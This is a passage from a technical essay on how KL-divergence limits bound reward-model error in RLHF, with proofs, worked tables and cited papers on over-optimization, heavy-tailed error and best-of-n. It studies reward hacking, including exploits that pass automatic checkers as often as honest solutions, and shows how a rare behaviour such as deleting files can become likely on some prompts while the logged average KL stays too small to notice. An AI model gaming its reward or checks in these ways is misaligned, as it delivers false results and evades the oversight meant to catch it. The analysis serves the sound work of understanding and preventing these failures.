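averaged over policies drawn from Q. L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution that supplied its training data, and C² is the average squared density ratio between the policy's distribution and that one. For the chatbot that moves from even odds to nine to one, C is 1.28. But C is always at least exp(KL / 2), so at 10 nats it is at least 148. Even if the reward model's typical error on the reference's replies is only 0.1, the limit is then at least 14.8, far above the largest possible error of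 1.

A KL budget doesn't cap C either. Suppose a policy produces some reply 1% of the time, the reference produces it once in a billion times, and the two otherwise behave alike. The KL is only 0.15 nats, but C is 316. For an error between 0 and 1, this makes the bound far too pessimistic, because changing 1% of replies can raise the average error by at most 0.01. The chi-squared factor allows for large errors on rare replies even when the error's range rules them out.

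Tang and colleagues also split C into a factor for the policy and one for the prompts. If users' prompts differ from those in the labelled data, the prompt factor exceeds 1 even when the policy is identical to the reference, and no KL from the reference measures this difference.

The policy's own KL appears in the remaining source of error. Developers estimate it from the log ratios of sampled replies, and Tang and colleagues analyse a version that clips these at plus or minus tau. With a tau of 10, a reply with a log ratio of 30 counts as 10, so the penalty is too small for the most extreme departures. More data can't correct this. A larger tau reduces the problem but increases the sampling error. For 10,000 prompts with four replies each, their best compromise clips about 4% of the log ratios. They call their rule for choosing tau a heuristic when developers set tau from the same sample.

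This analysis carries out only the change of measure for the reward model. Tang and colleagues assume a limit on L instead of deriving one from the number of comparisons, and they note that pairwise preferences typically don't reveal L directly. A developer who wanted a complete guarantee would have to derive that limit separately.

### A bound from stability

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound the sampling error without any KL between parameter distributions. They use algorithmic stability, which measures how much replacing one training prompt can change the trained policy's objective on any prompt. If that change is small, performance on the training prompts must be close to performance on new ones. The policy's KL from the reference remains in the objective as an exact penalty.

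They prove that the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks roughly like 1 / sqrt(n), where n is the number of training prompts. The result requires the features of the training prompts and replies to cover nearly all the features that matter, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. They guarantee this rate after n² steps of plain gradient ascent, or n⁴ steps of the stochastic version, which is closer to practice. With 10,000 prompts, n⁴ is 10^16 steps. In simulations in 24 and 32 dimensions, the gap depended on n as predicted.

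A weaker KL penalty also loosens this bound. Halving the penalty's weight is equivalent to doubling the reward, and the bound's stability constant grows with the size of the reward.

But Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available for every prompt and reply and is a linear function of known features, so the proxy error is zero. If the prompts are varied enough, training recovers the true reward's parameters exactly. Their theorem concerns generalization from training prompts to new prompts, and it doesn't limit how far a policy can exploit a wrong reward. They warn that applying the theorem where preferences are not linear could lead people to underestimate alignment errors, and that a stable method will carry biases in its training data into the deployed model.

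## How much proxy error can a policy within a KL budget exploit?

If the proxy error is sub-Gaussian with scale sigma under the reference policy, no policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average error by more than sigma × sqrt(2K). Developers can use this limit only if they know how the error varies over the reference policy's outputs, which is hard to establish.

### The bound and its proof

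Let e be the proxy error and m its average under the reference.

1. Apply the Donsker-Varadhan formula with lambda × (e − m) as the function, for any positive lambda:

 lambda × (E_policy[e] − m) ≤ KL(policy || reference) + log E_ref[exp(lambda × (e − m))].

2. The sub-Gaussian assumption limits the last term to lambda² × sigma² / 2. Dividing by lambda gives

 E_policy[e] − m ≤ KL / lambda + lambda × sigma² / 2.

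3. The left side doesn't contain lambda, so the inequality also holds for the lambda that makes the right side smallest, which is sqrt(2 KL) / sigma. The result is

 E_policy[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ sigma × sqrt( 2 KL(policy || reference) ).

With many prompts, we average step 2 over the prompts before choosing lambda. The KL is then the average over prompts, but sigma must be valid for each prompt separately.

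Raising the average error by one sigma takes at least 0.5 nats of KL, two sigmas at least 2 nats, and four sigmas at least 8. If the error is normally distributed, tilting the reference by the error reaches this limit, so no bound that uses only K and sigma can be tighter. For the chatbot that flatters nine times in ten, sigma is 1 and the KL is 0.368 nats, so the limit is 0.86. Its average error rose by 0.8, which is close to that limit.

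A policy farther from the reference can exploit less proxy error than a closer one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three outputs that are equally likely under the reference. All three are worthless, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.28 nats from the reference, and its average error falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy is only 0.013 nats away, but its average error rises to 0.40 because it gives the second output that probability.

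### What one must know about the error

Different facts about the error lead to different bounds on its increase:

| Known about the error under the reference | Bound on the increase |
|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian scale sigma | sigma × sqrt(2 KL) |
| Width M of its range | M × sqrt(KL / 2) |
| Standard deviation s | s × sqrt(chi-squared divergence) |

The second row follows from the first, because sigma is at most M / 2. It also follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which the probabilities that two distributions K nats apart give any event differ by at most sqrt(K / 2). The bound is vacuous at 2 nats or more. Knowing M requires limits on both the true reward and the proxy. Wahi notes that if both lie between 0 and 1, the error can range from −1 to 1, so M can be as large as 2.

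Knowing the reference's average error gives a tighter bound. Suppose the error lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.01 under the reference. If a policy's KL divergence from the reference is one nat, Pinsker's inequality allows its average error to be as high as 0.72. The data-processing inequality lowers that limit to 0.36. To see why, imagine one coin whose chance of heads is the policy's average error and another whose chance is the reference's. The inequality implies that the KL divergence between the two coin flips is also at most one nat.

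The third row requires only a standard deviation, but it replaces the KL with a stricter measure of distance. Let w be the density ratio, whose average under the reference is 1. Then

E_policy[e] − E_ref[e] = Cov_ref(e, w) ≤ s × sqrt( Var_ref(w) ),

where Cov_ref is the covariance under the reference and the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The variance of w is the chi-squared divergence. For the chatbot it is 0.64, and the bound of 0.8 is exact. At larger distances it grows quickly, since the chi-squared divergence is at least exp(KL) − 1.

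Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which many researchers had taken to be the exact value. Mroueh derives the corresponding limit on the chi-squared divergence, (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). With n = 1,000, the KL is at most 5.9 nats, so a sub-Gaussian error can rise by at most 3.4 sigma. If we know only the error's standard deviation, the chi-squared limit allows a rise of up to 22 standard deviations.

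Sigma can be far larger than the standard deviation, s. Suppose the error is 1,000 on one reference output in a million and 0 on the rest. Then s is 1, but the smallest valid sigma is about 190. Careful raters who scored 10,000 reference outputs would have a 99% chance of seeing no error. A developer can therefore estimate s from a sample, but usually has to assume sigma.

Rare, large errors also matter more as optimization gets stronger. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's inaccuracy with a quantity that depends on the strength of the tilt. With no tilt, it equals the mean squared error under the reference policy, and as the tilt grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any output.

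### Normal rewards with independent error

A limit on error doesn't determine how much true reward a policy gains. Suppose the true reward and the proxy error are independent and normally distributed over the reference policy's outputs, with standard deviations sigma_V and sigma_X. The proxy reward is their sum, so its variance is sigma_U² = sigma_V² + sigma_X².

Tilting by exp(proxy reward / beta) multiplies each output's probability by exp(true reward / beta) × exp(error / beta). Since the two parts are independent, each shifts separately. The average true reward rises by sigma_V² / beta and the average error by sigma_X² / beta, and the KL is sigma_U² / (2 beta²). Eliminating beta gives

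proxy gain = sigma_U × sqrt(2 KL),

which divides between true reward and error in proportion to their variances. With sigma_V = 4 and sigma_X = 3, the proxy's standard deviation is 5 and 64% of every gain is real:

| KL in nats | Proxy gain | True gain | Increase in error | Limit on the increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 8 | 20 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 12 |

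The increase stays below the limit because the policy tilts toward the proxy reward, not toward the error alone.

Developers can sometimes turn the limit into a guarantee of improvement. The true gain equals the proxy gain minus the increase in error, so it is at least

proxy gain − sigma_X × sqrt(2 KL).

At 2 nats, this guarantees 4 of the 6.4 points. The guarantee doesn't require independence, but it is useful only if the measured proxy gain exceeds the error limit.

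### True reward can fall within the budget

When error and true reward are negatively correlated, the proxy gain may be too small to guarantee that the true reward rises. For example, if the true reward has a standard deviation of 3, the error has a standard deviation of 5, and their correlation is −0.8, then at a KL divergence of 2 nats the proxy reward rises by 6.3. The error rises by 8.2, which is within its limit of 10, and the true reward therefore falls by 1.9.

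When the two are jointly normal, the true reward moves in one direction only, because its change is a fixed multiple of sqrt(KL). In over-optimization it usually rises first and then falls, which requires the relation between proxy and true reward to be different among the highest-scoring outputs. Wahi constructs a case with five outputs. Tilting the reference toward the proxy gives these probabilities:

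| True reward | Proxy reward | Reference | At 1.15 nats | At 2.66 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.300 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.553 | 0.195 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.035 | 0.249 | 0.471 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.057 | 0.333 |

The average true reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67 at a KL divergence of about 1.15 nats, then drops to 0.40 at 2.66 nats. The average proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.30 to 0.79 to 0.92. The proxy correctly ranks the quality of the reference policy's usual outputs. It misjudges two outputs that the reference produces 4% of the time, and these errors outweigh the gains from its correct rankings only once the policy has moved far enough from the reference.

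A proxy can therefore look accurate on ordinary outputs, yet tuning on it can still make outputs worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a weighted sum of real acceptability and a spurious component. It gives a two-output example where tuning makes acceptable outputs less common, even though the reward looked predictive during training.

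### How much proxy reward can a budget buy?

The proof works for any sub-Gaussian function of the output, including the proxy reward itself. In the version of the paper written with Apoorva Nitsure, Mroueh proves that the proxy gain is at most sigma × sqrt(2 KL), where sigma is now the proxy reward's scale under the reference. Earlier experiments had shown roughly this square-root growth. A better algorithm can't exceed the limit, because the limit depends only on the KL and the proxy reward's tails under the reference.

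For rewards with somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma, the limit gains a term proportional to the KL:

sigma × sqrt(2 KL) + c × KL,

where c measures how slowly the tail shrinks. Mroueh suggests looking for a reference with such tails in order to raise the ceiling on improvement. But if the error is what makes the tail heavier, the same term raises the ceiling on exploitation.

Mroueh also derives a limit on the true gain of a policy optimized for the proxy. It subtracts a penalty from the square-root bound:

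true gain ≤ sigma × sqrt(2 KL) − delta × KL*,

where KL* is the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the true reward. If the two divergences are equal, with sigma at 1 and delta at 0.5, this ceiling peaks at 2 nats and returns to zero at 8. The shape resembles over-optimization, but it comes from an assumption that the proxy overestimates quality by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL*.

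If a proxy's error is at most epsilon in either direction on every output, the average error can change by at most 2 × epsilon, whatever the policy's KL. Fitting a reward model to sampled comparisons doesn't establish such a bound on every output.

### The exact gain at the optimum

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper bound on proxy gain with an equation for the tilted distribution. In that distribution,

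proxy reward = beta × log(density ratio) + a constant.

Averaging this equation under the policy gives beta × KL(policy || reference) plus the constant. Averaging it under the reference gives −beta × KL(reference || policy) plus the same constant. Subtracting one from the other leaves

proxy gain = beta × ( KL(policy || reference) + KL(reference || policy) ).

For the chatbot, this is 0.455 × (0.368 + 0.511), or 0.4, the actual gain. The equation requires no assumption about tails except that the averages are finite. When the proxy reward is normal, the two KLs are equal and the equation reduces to sigma × sqrt(2 KL).

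A second result of theirs gives the true gain from optimizing a proxy:

true gain = Cov_ref( true reward, exp(proxy reward / beta) / E_ref[exp(proxy reward / beta)] ).

The second argument is the density ratio. When beta is large, the true gain is approximately Cov_ref(true reward, proxy reward) / beta, so correlation under the reference predicts early progress. For the chatbot, this covariance is −0.4. As beta shrinks, the density ratio puts more weight on the outputs with the highest proxy reward, and the true gain depends on whether those outputs also have high true reward.

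Every term in this formula concerns the reference policy's outputs, so developers with a trusted way to score a sample of them could compare candidate reward models before training any policy. The estimate becomes less reliable at small beta, where a few outputs get most of the weight.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare the policy that is optimal for the true reward (the ideal policy) with the one that is optimal for the proxy, at the same beta. The proxy policy's density ratio is the ideal policy's multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(error / beta), and the loss of true reward is a covariance that contains this factor. The factor grows exponentially with the error and with 1 / beta, but the loss need not, although they describe it that way. In the normal example with independent error, both policies gain 6.4 points of true reward at a beta of 2.5, so there is no loss. The error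 instead increases the KL, from 1.28 nats for the ideal policy to 2 for the proxy policy. An ideal policy that used 2 nats would gain 8 points.

Averaging several reward models reduces errors that are independent between them but keeps any error they all share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true reward converges, at a rate of 1 / sqrt(number of models), to that of a policy optimized for the models' average.

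### Four methods measured against the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the largest possible reward gain at each KL and compared the gains from four methods with it. The methods were best-of-n with n up to 10,000, PPO, GRPO (a variant of PPO that compares each reply's reward with those of other replies to the same prompt) and DPO (trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies). They tested summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit posts, and safety with Zephyr-7B on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies.

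Best-of-n was at or near the limit at every KL tested, while the other three methods were well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. However, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 generations per prompt to approach the limit at the high end of the KL range.

The limit is an estimate from 10,000 reference outputs per prompt. This method can't measure a KL above log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, because it only reweights the sampled outputs. The estimates had mostly converged by about 1,000 outputs, except when beta was small.

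The experiments measured the reward that the methods were optimizing and did not test for reward hacking. They still bear on proxy error, because a PPO policy that uses twice the necessary KL to reach a given proxy gain has an error bound 1.41 times as high, and therefore a smaller guaranteed true gain.

### Heavy-tailed error

KL bounds fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily large average error even with an arbitrarily small KL.

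The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a constant c and a threshold t. Raise the probability of all outputs with an error above t, in equal proportion, until their total is c / t, and scale down the rest. These outputs have errors of at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL is approximately

(c / t) × log( (c / t) / P_ref(error > t) ).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the KL goes to zero as t increases. Suppose the reference produces an error above t with probability 1 / t³, and let c be 10:

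| Threshold t | Reference probability of a larger error | Policy's probability | Increase in average error | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−6) | 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10^(−9) | 0.01 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10^(−12) | 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^(−18) | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

With a normal tail, the logarithm grows like t² / 2 and the KL increases with t, so the trick doesn't help. An exponential tail is the borderline case. The KL levels off as t increases, and each further unit of average error requires a fixed number of additional nats. This linear relation corresponds to the c × KL term in the sub-gamma bound.

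The construction also works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. It multiplies the probabilities of all texts with the same reward by the same factor, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals the KL divergence between the corresponding distributions of rewards.

If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL is tiny. The policies in the lower rows therefore have a much higher proxy reward than the reference but almost the same true reward. They also behave like the reference nearly all the time, so the problem is hard to notice from a few outputs.

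Training may not find these policies. An ordinary training algorithm has to sample an extreme output before it can reinforce it, and developers who look for outliers in the reward might then catch it. Kwa and colleagues say that these policies are one family of high scorers, not a unique optimum, and that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. They are more pessimistic about training in which developers cap the KL or steer it toward a target. A policy that already has a high proxy reward can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, but to stay within the cap it must make them less frequent or let its ordinary replies get worse. In their informal model, letting ordinary replies get worse is the better way to raise the proxy reward.

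The problem isn't specific to KL. It also arises when one keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, outputs that pass are increasingly likely to do so because of a huge error, and their average true reward returns to the reference policy's average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that whether over-optimizing a measure is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two.

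### Light tails and independence

By contrast, *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as beta goes to zero. As in the normal example, independence lets the tilt act on the error and the true reward separately, so the true reward rises as it would if there were no error, although the error uses up part of the KL.

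Independence is a strong assumption, and seemingly mild replacements for it fail. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true reward V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Nearly all outputs with a very high proxy score have V between −1 and 1, because the error can raise the score only in that range, so the average true reward can't grow beyond 1. The paper gives its limit as 0, but it should be 1, since outputs with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass a high threshold.

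Kwa and colleagues use dependence between error and true reward to explain why over-optimization occurs even with reward models that look light-tailed. Outputs with a large error may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, so the policy loses true reward as its error increases.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Nobody can observe the error's tail directly, so Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a far more realistic reference, Starling's scores looked approximately normal.

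They then searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about exp(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise the average reward by only 0.019. Such a large divergence for a small gain is the reverse of the heavy-tailed pattern, though the search covered only a small part of the possible sequences.

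A light-tailed proxy reward suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy tail in the error would normally show up in the proxy reward unless the true reward cancelled it. But 16,000 samples provide little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy 10 nats from the reference can produce such outputs routinely.

In later work on ordinary chat models, Zhang and colleagues also report that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. To study heavy tails, they had to create them with a power transform that stretches the scores without changing their order.

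*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the reward tail separately for each prompt. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be heavy-tailed in the usual sense. The paper instead measures how quickly outputs become rarer near the maximum score, by applying the Hill estimator, a standard tool for heavy tails, to 1 / (1 − reward). The estimate depends on how many top samples one includes, because too few make it noisy and too many add samples from the middle of the distribution.

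### Bounded rewards

A simple reply to the heavy-tail theorem is that real rewards are bounded. Aminian and colleagues point out that a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, so some output has the highest reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* accepts this and says that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents the failure it describes.

Bounding the proxy error keeps its average finite, but the average can still be large at a small KL divergence. If the error in the table above could never exceed 10,000, the policy with a threshold of 1,000 would still raise the average error by almost 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, and Pinsker's inequality would permit an increase of about 2,700. The guarantee is useful only when the largest possible error is close to the scale of ordinary rewards.

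Developers can enforce a smaller range by clipping the proxy reward, which helps if the true reward has a limited range too. Otherwise clipping adds its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

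## How cheaply can a rare behaviour become nearly certain?

Making a behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) nats from the reference policy, where p is the behaviour's probability under that policy. For a behaviour that occurs in one in a million replies, this is 13.8 nats. A bound on average proxy error helps little when developers are worried about one particular act, such as an assistant deleting a user's files. They then need to know how likely that act can become within a given KL budget.

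### The price of one behaviour

Suppose training raises the probability of a behaviour from p to q. Recording only whether each reply shows the behaviour turns the two policies into two coins. By the data-processing inequality,

KL(policy || reference) ≥ q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log( (1 − q) / (1 − p) ).

The KL equals the right-hand side for the policy that multiplies the reference probability of every reply showing the behaviour by q / p, and that of every other reply by (1 − q) / (1 − p), because the density ratio then takes only two values. When q is 1, this policy is the reference restricted to replies that show the behaviour, and the KL is log(1/p).

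| New probability q | Nats, if p is one in 1,000 | Nats, if p is one in a million | Nats, if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 90% | 5.9 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

In the middle column, the first step multiplies the behaviour's probability by ten thousand and uses less than 0.1 nats. A budget of 1 nat is enough to raise the probability to about 9.5%.

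The same formula also gives some protection. The terms that involve only q add up to minus the entropy of a coin flip, which is at most log 2. With a budget of K nats, therefore,

q ≤ ( K + log 2 ) / log(1/p).

For a one-in-a-million behaviour, this simple limit is 12.3% at 1 nat, against an exact maximum of 9.5%. At 3 nats, the limit is 26.7% and the exact maximum is 25.9%. Very rare behaviours therefore stay uncommon under small budgets, but extra rarity lowers the limit only through a logarithm. If the reference showed the behaviour once in a trillion replies, a million times less often, the exact maximum at 1 nat would still be 4.3%.

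Keeping a behaviour uncommon may not be enough if the behaviour is deleting files. To keep a one-in-a-million behaviour below one in 10,000, the budget would have to be under 0.0004 nats, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats. Developers also seldom know p. If 10,000 sampled replies contain no instance of the behaviour, p could still be as high as 0.0003 at the usual 95% confidence, and a budget of only 8.1 nats would then let the behaviour become certain.

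Common bounds on the coin formula are very loose at these probabilities. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives Pinsker's lower bound and a simple upper bound. For a move from one in a million to one half, these are 0.5 and 250,000 nats, while the exact value is 6.2. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) sharpens Pinsker's inequality when both probabilities are small. For a move from one in a million to 1%, this raises the lower bound from 0.0002 to 0.005 nats, but the exact value is 0.08.

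### A penalty has a threshold

A KL penalty sets no limit on q. It charges beta for each nat, and the policy buys the behaviour if the extra reward is worth the charge. If every reply that shows the behaviour scores D more than every reply that does not, the optimum shifts the odds as it did for the flattering chatbot:

new odds of the behaviour = reference odds × exp(D / beta).

The behaviour becomes an even bet when D is about beta × log(1/p). At that point the extra reward from always showing the behaviour just equals the penalty for doing so. With a beta of 0.1 and a one-in-a-million behaviour, this happens at a D of about 1.4:

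| Reward advantage D | Probability at the optimum | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 1.0 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 1.2 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 55% | 6.9 |
| 1.6 | 90% | 12.1 |
| 1.8 | 98.5% | 13.5 |

A behaviour that looks well controlled at an advantage of 1.0 dominates at 1.8, and a small revision of the reward model could raise the advantage that much. A budget of 1 nat would have capped the behaviour's probability at 9.5% in every row.

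Variation among the ordinary replies raises the threshold, because the penalized optimum also gives more weight to the higher-scoring ones. If their rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 and beta is 0.1, the exploit has to score about 1.8 above their mean, rather than 1.4, to reach a probability of one half.

The table describes the exact optimum, which a training run may not reach. A run that samples a million replies from the reference has a 63% chance of producing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once. Partial versions of an exploit can shorten the search if they are more common and earn some extra reward.

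### When a small average hides a large change

Developers usually look at an average KL, and there are two ways for a drastic change to leave that average small.

The first is averaging over prompts. Suppose the policy makes a one-in-a-million behaviour certain on 1% of prompts and is unchanged on the rest. The KL is 13.8 nats on those prompts and 0.14 on average. If the behaviour depends on a phrase that occurs in one prompt in 10,000, the average is 0.0014 nats, which is too small to notice on a training dashboard. An average budget of 1 nat can make the behaviour certain on 7.2% of prompts. Spreading the same number of bad replies evenly over all prompts would use only 0.74 nats, but each prompt would then produce the behaviour only 7.2% of the time.

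Unlike an average budget, a penalty is as strong on rare prompts as on common ones. The penalized objective is a sum over prompts, so its optimum can be found separately for each prompt, and the threshold on D does not depend on how common the prompt is. But the policy can cross that threshold on a few rare prompts without noticeably changing the logged average.

The second is paying early in a long text. A text's KL adds up over its tokens, but once a policy has forced an unusual opening, the reference itself may expect more of the same. Suppose a chatbot's first empty reply in a conversation has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference, the second has one in 10, and each of the next 18 has nine in 10. Twenty empty replies in a row then cost

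9.2 + 2.3 + 18 × 0.105 = 13.4 nats.

If every empty reply were as surprising as the first, the cost would be 184 nats.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observed this in a language model trained under a fixed KL budget. Switching to a simple pattern used KL "upfront", and continuing it used very little more. They advise developers to consider total KL rather than KL per token. A 13.8-nat switch at the start of a 1,000-token reply averages 0.014 nats per token, and a longer reply lowers that average further even though more text comes after the switch.

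Training on automatically checked mathematics also concentrates its changes in a minority of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions improved by reinforcement learning, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence at each token, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds log 2. In answers to AIME 2024 competition problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the more constrained SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of an answer and rose slightly again at the end.

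The team then let the original model write the answers and substituted tokens from the trained model only where the two disagreed strongly. For SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per answer (3.9%) raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's own level. Substituting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy back to 8%. DAPO had gained more accuracy from training, and recovering its level of over 44% took about 280 tokens (7.8%).

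These changes are improvements, not exploits, but they show how much a policy can alter its results while most of its next-token predictions stay the same. Changing only a few tokens doesn't imply a small total KL divergence. If the original model gave each of the 38 substituted tokens a probability of one fifth, forcing them all would add up to 61 nats, though that is only about 0.06 per token in an answer of that length.

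Most of the changes favoured tokens that were already likely under the original model. At the strongly divergent positions, the trained model's top token was among the original's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This pattern depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that RLRT made tokens with an original probability below one in 1,000 the top choice more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. Raising such a token's probability to one half requires a KL divergence of at least 2.8 nats from the original model at that position, and making it certain requires at least 6.9.

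### Best-of-n pays more for rare behaviours

Best-of-n sampling can multiply the probability of any behaviour by at most n, however high the proxy reward scores it, whereas a KL budget sets no such cap. Best-of-n can return a reply only if it is among the n draws, and the chance that at least one draw shows a behaviour of probability p is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most n × p. Mroueh's bounds on the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL, give the same cap in the limit where the divergence depends only on the largest density ratio.

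For a one-in-a-million exploit, the table compares best-of-n, whose KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, with the most that any policy could do with that much KL:

| n | Limit on KL in nats | Most that best-of-n can reach | Most that any policy with this KL can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.001% | 13% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.01% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.0% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63% | 94% |

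Two systems with the same KL can therefore carry very different risks. Best-of-1,000 uses its 5.9 nats to shift probability toward the top of the whole ranking, and it can't use them all on a single rare reply, as a trained policy can. This is one argument for capping the density ratio as well as the KL.

The cap gives less protection when the exploit is merely uncommon. In Wahi's example with five outputs, the highest-scoring one has a true reward of 0.10 and a reference probability of 0.5%. The average true reward under best-of-n peaks at 0.68 with eight draws. With 100 draws, best-of-n returns the bad output 39% of the time and the average falls to 0.29, slightly below the reference's 0.31. With 1,000 draws, it returns that output 99% of the time.

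The KL formula also overstates the distance in such cases. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely outputs, where the true KL never exceeds log 2 but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. In Wahi's example the KL can't exceed log 200, or 5.3 nats, but the formula gives 7.3 at 4,096 draws. Someone who used the formula to measure exposure would think the policy was still changing after it had settled on the bad output. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats.

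Soft best-of-n, which Aminian and colleagues analyse, picks among the n candidates at random with a preference for high scores, so it can still make a text at most n times as likely. Blockwise best-of-n chooses among n continuations after each stretch of text. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with about a tenth as many candidates. But the factors of n multiply across blocks, so choosing among ten candidates at each of five blocks could make a text up to 100,000 times as likely.

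### Exploits that score the same as honest work

So far the exploit has scored higher than every other reply. But with an automatic checker that only accepts or rejects, it often earns exactly the same reward as an honest solution. At the optimum under a KL penalty, two replies with equal reward keep the odds they had under the reference, whatever beta is, because the optimum reweights each reply's reference probability according to its reward alone.

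Suppose the reference solves a programming task honestly 20% of the time, passes the tests with an exploit 2% of the time and otherwise fails. As beta shrinks, the policy approaches 91% honest solutions and 9% exploits. On a harder task, where the reference solves the task honestly 0.1% of the time and still uses the exploit 2% of the time, the policy approaches 95% exploits. No choice of beta improves the ratio of honest solutions to exploits on either task. Reaching these limits takes a KL of 1.5 nats on the first task and 3.9 on the second.

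*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, points out that the same rule can also keep a good image rare. If the image is much rarer under the reference than another with the same score, it stays much rarer after training. The paper considers this a failure of the fixed reference.

Actual training need not reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the qualitative prediction that, at a small beta, a network that can't represent the ideal distribution exactly tends to collapse onto a few accepted replies. For example, one policy might give varied replies that pass the check 99% of the time, while another gives repetitive replies that always pass. The extra percentage point makes up for only 0.1 nats of additional KL at a beta of 0.1, but for 10 nats at a beta of 0.001, where the repetitive policy can score higher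 on the training objective despite being much farther from the reference. The policy may collapse onto honest replies or onto exploits, because both pass the check.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested what training does to equally rewarded exploits in a setting small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. The prompts are 64 multiplications of single-digit numbers, and the possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the checker accepts the correct answer and one designated wrong answer, called the leak. The policy is a transformer with 101,706 parameters, which they first trained to answer correctly 44% of the time and to give the leak occasionally. Their main measure is the hack fraction, the share of accepted probability that falls on the leak, averaged over prompts. It starts at 12.8% and would stay there at the exact penalized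 optimum.

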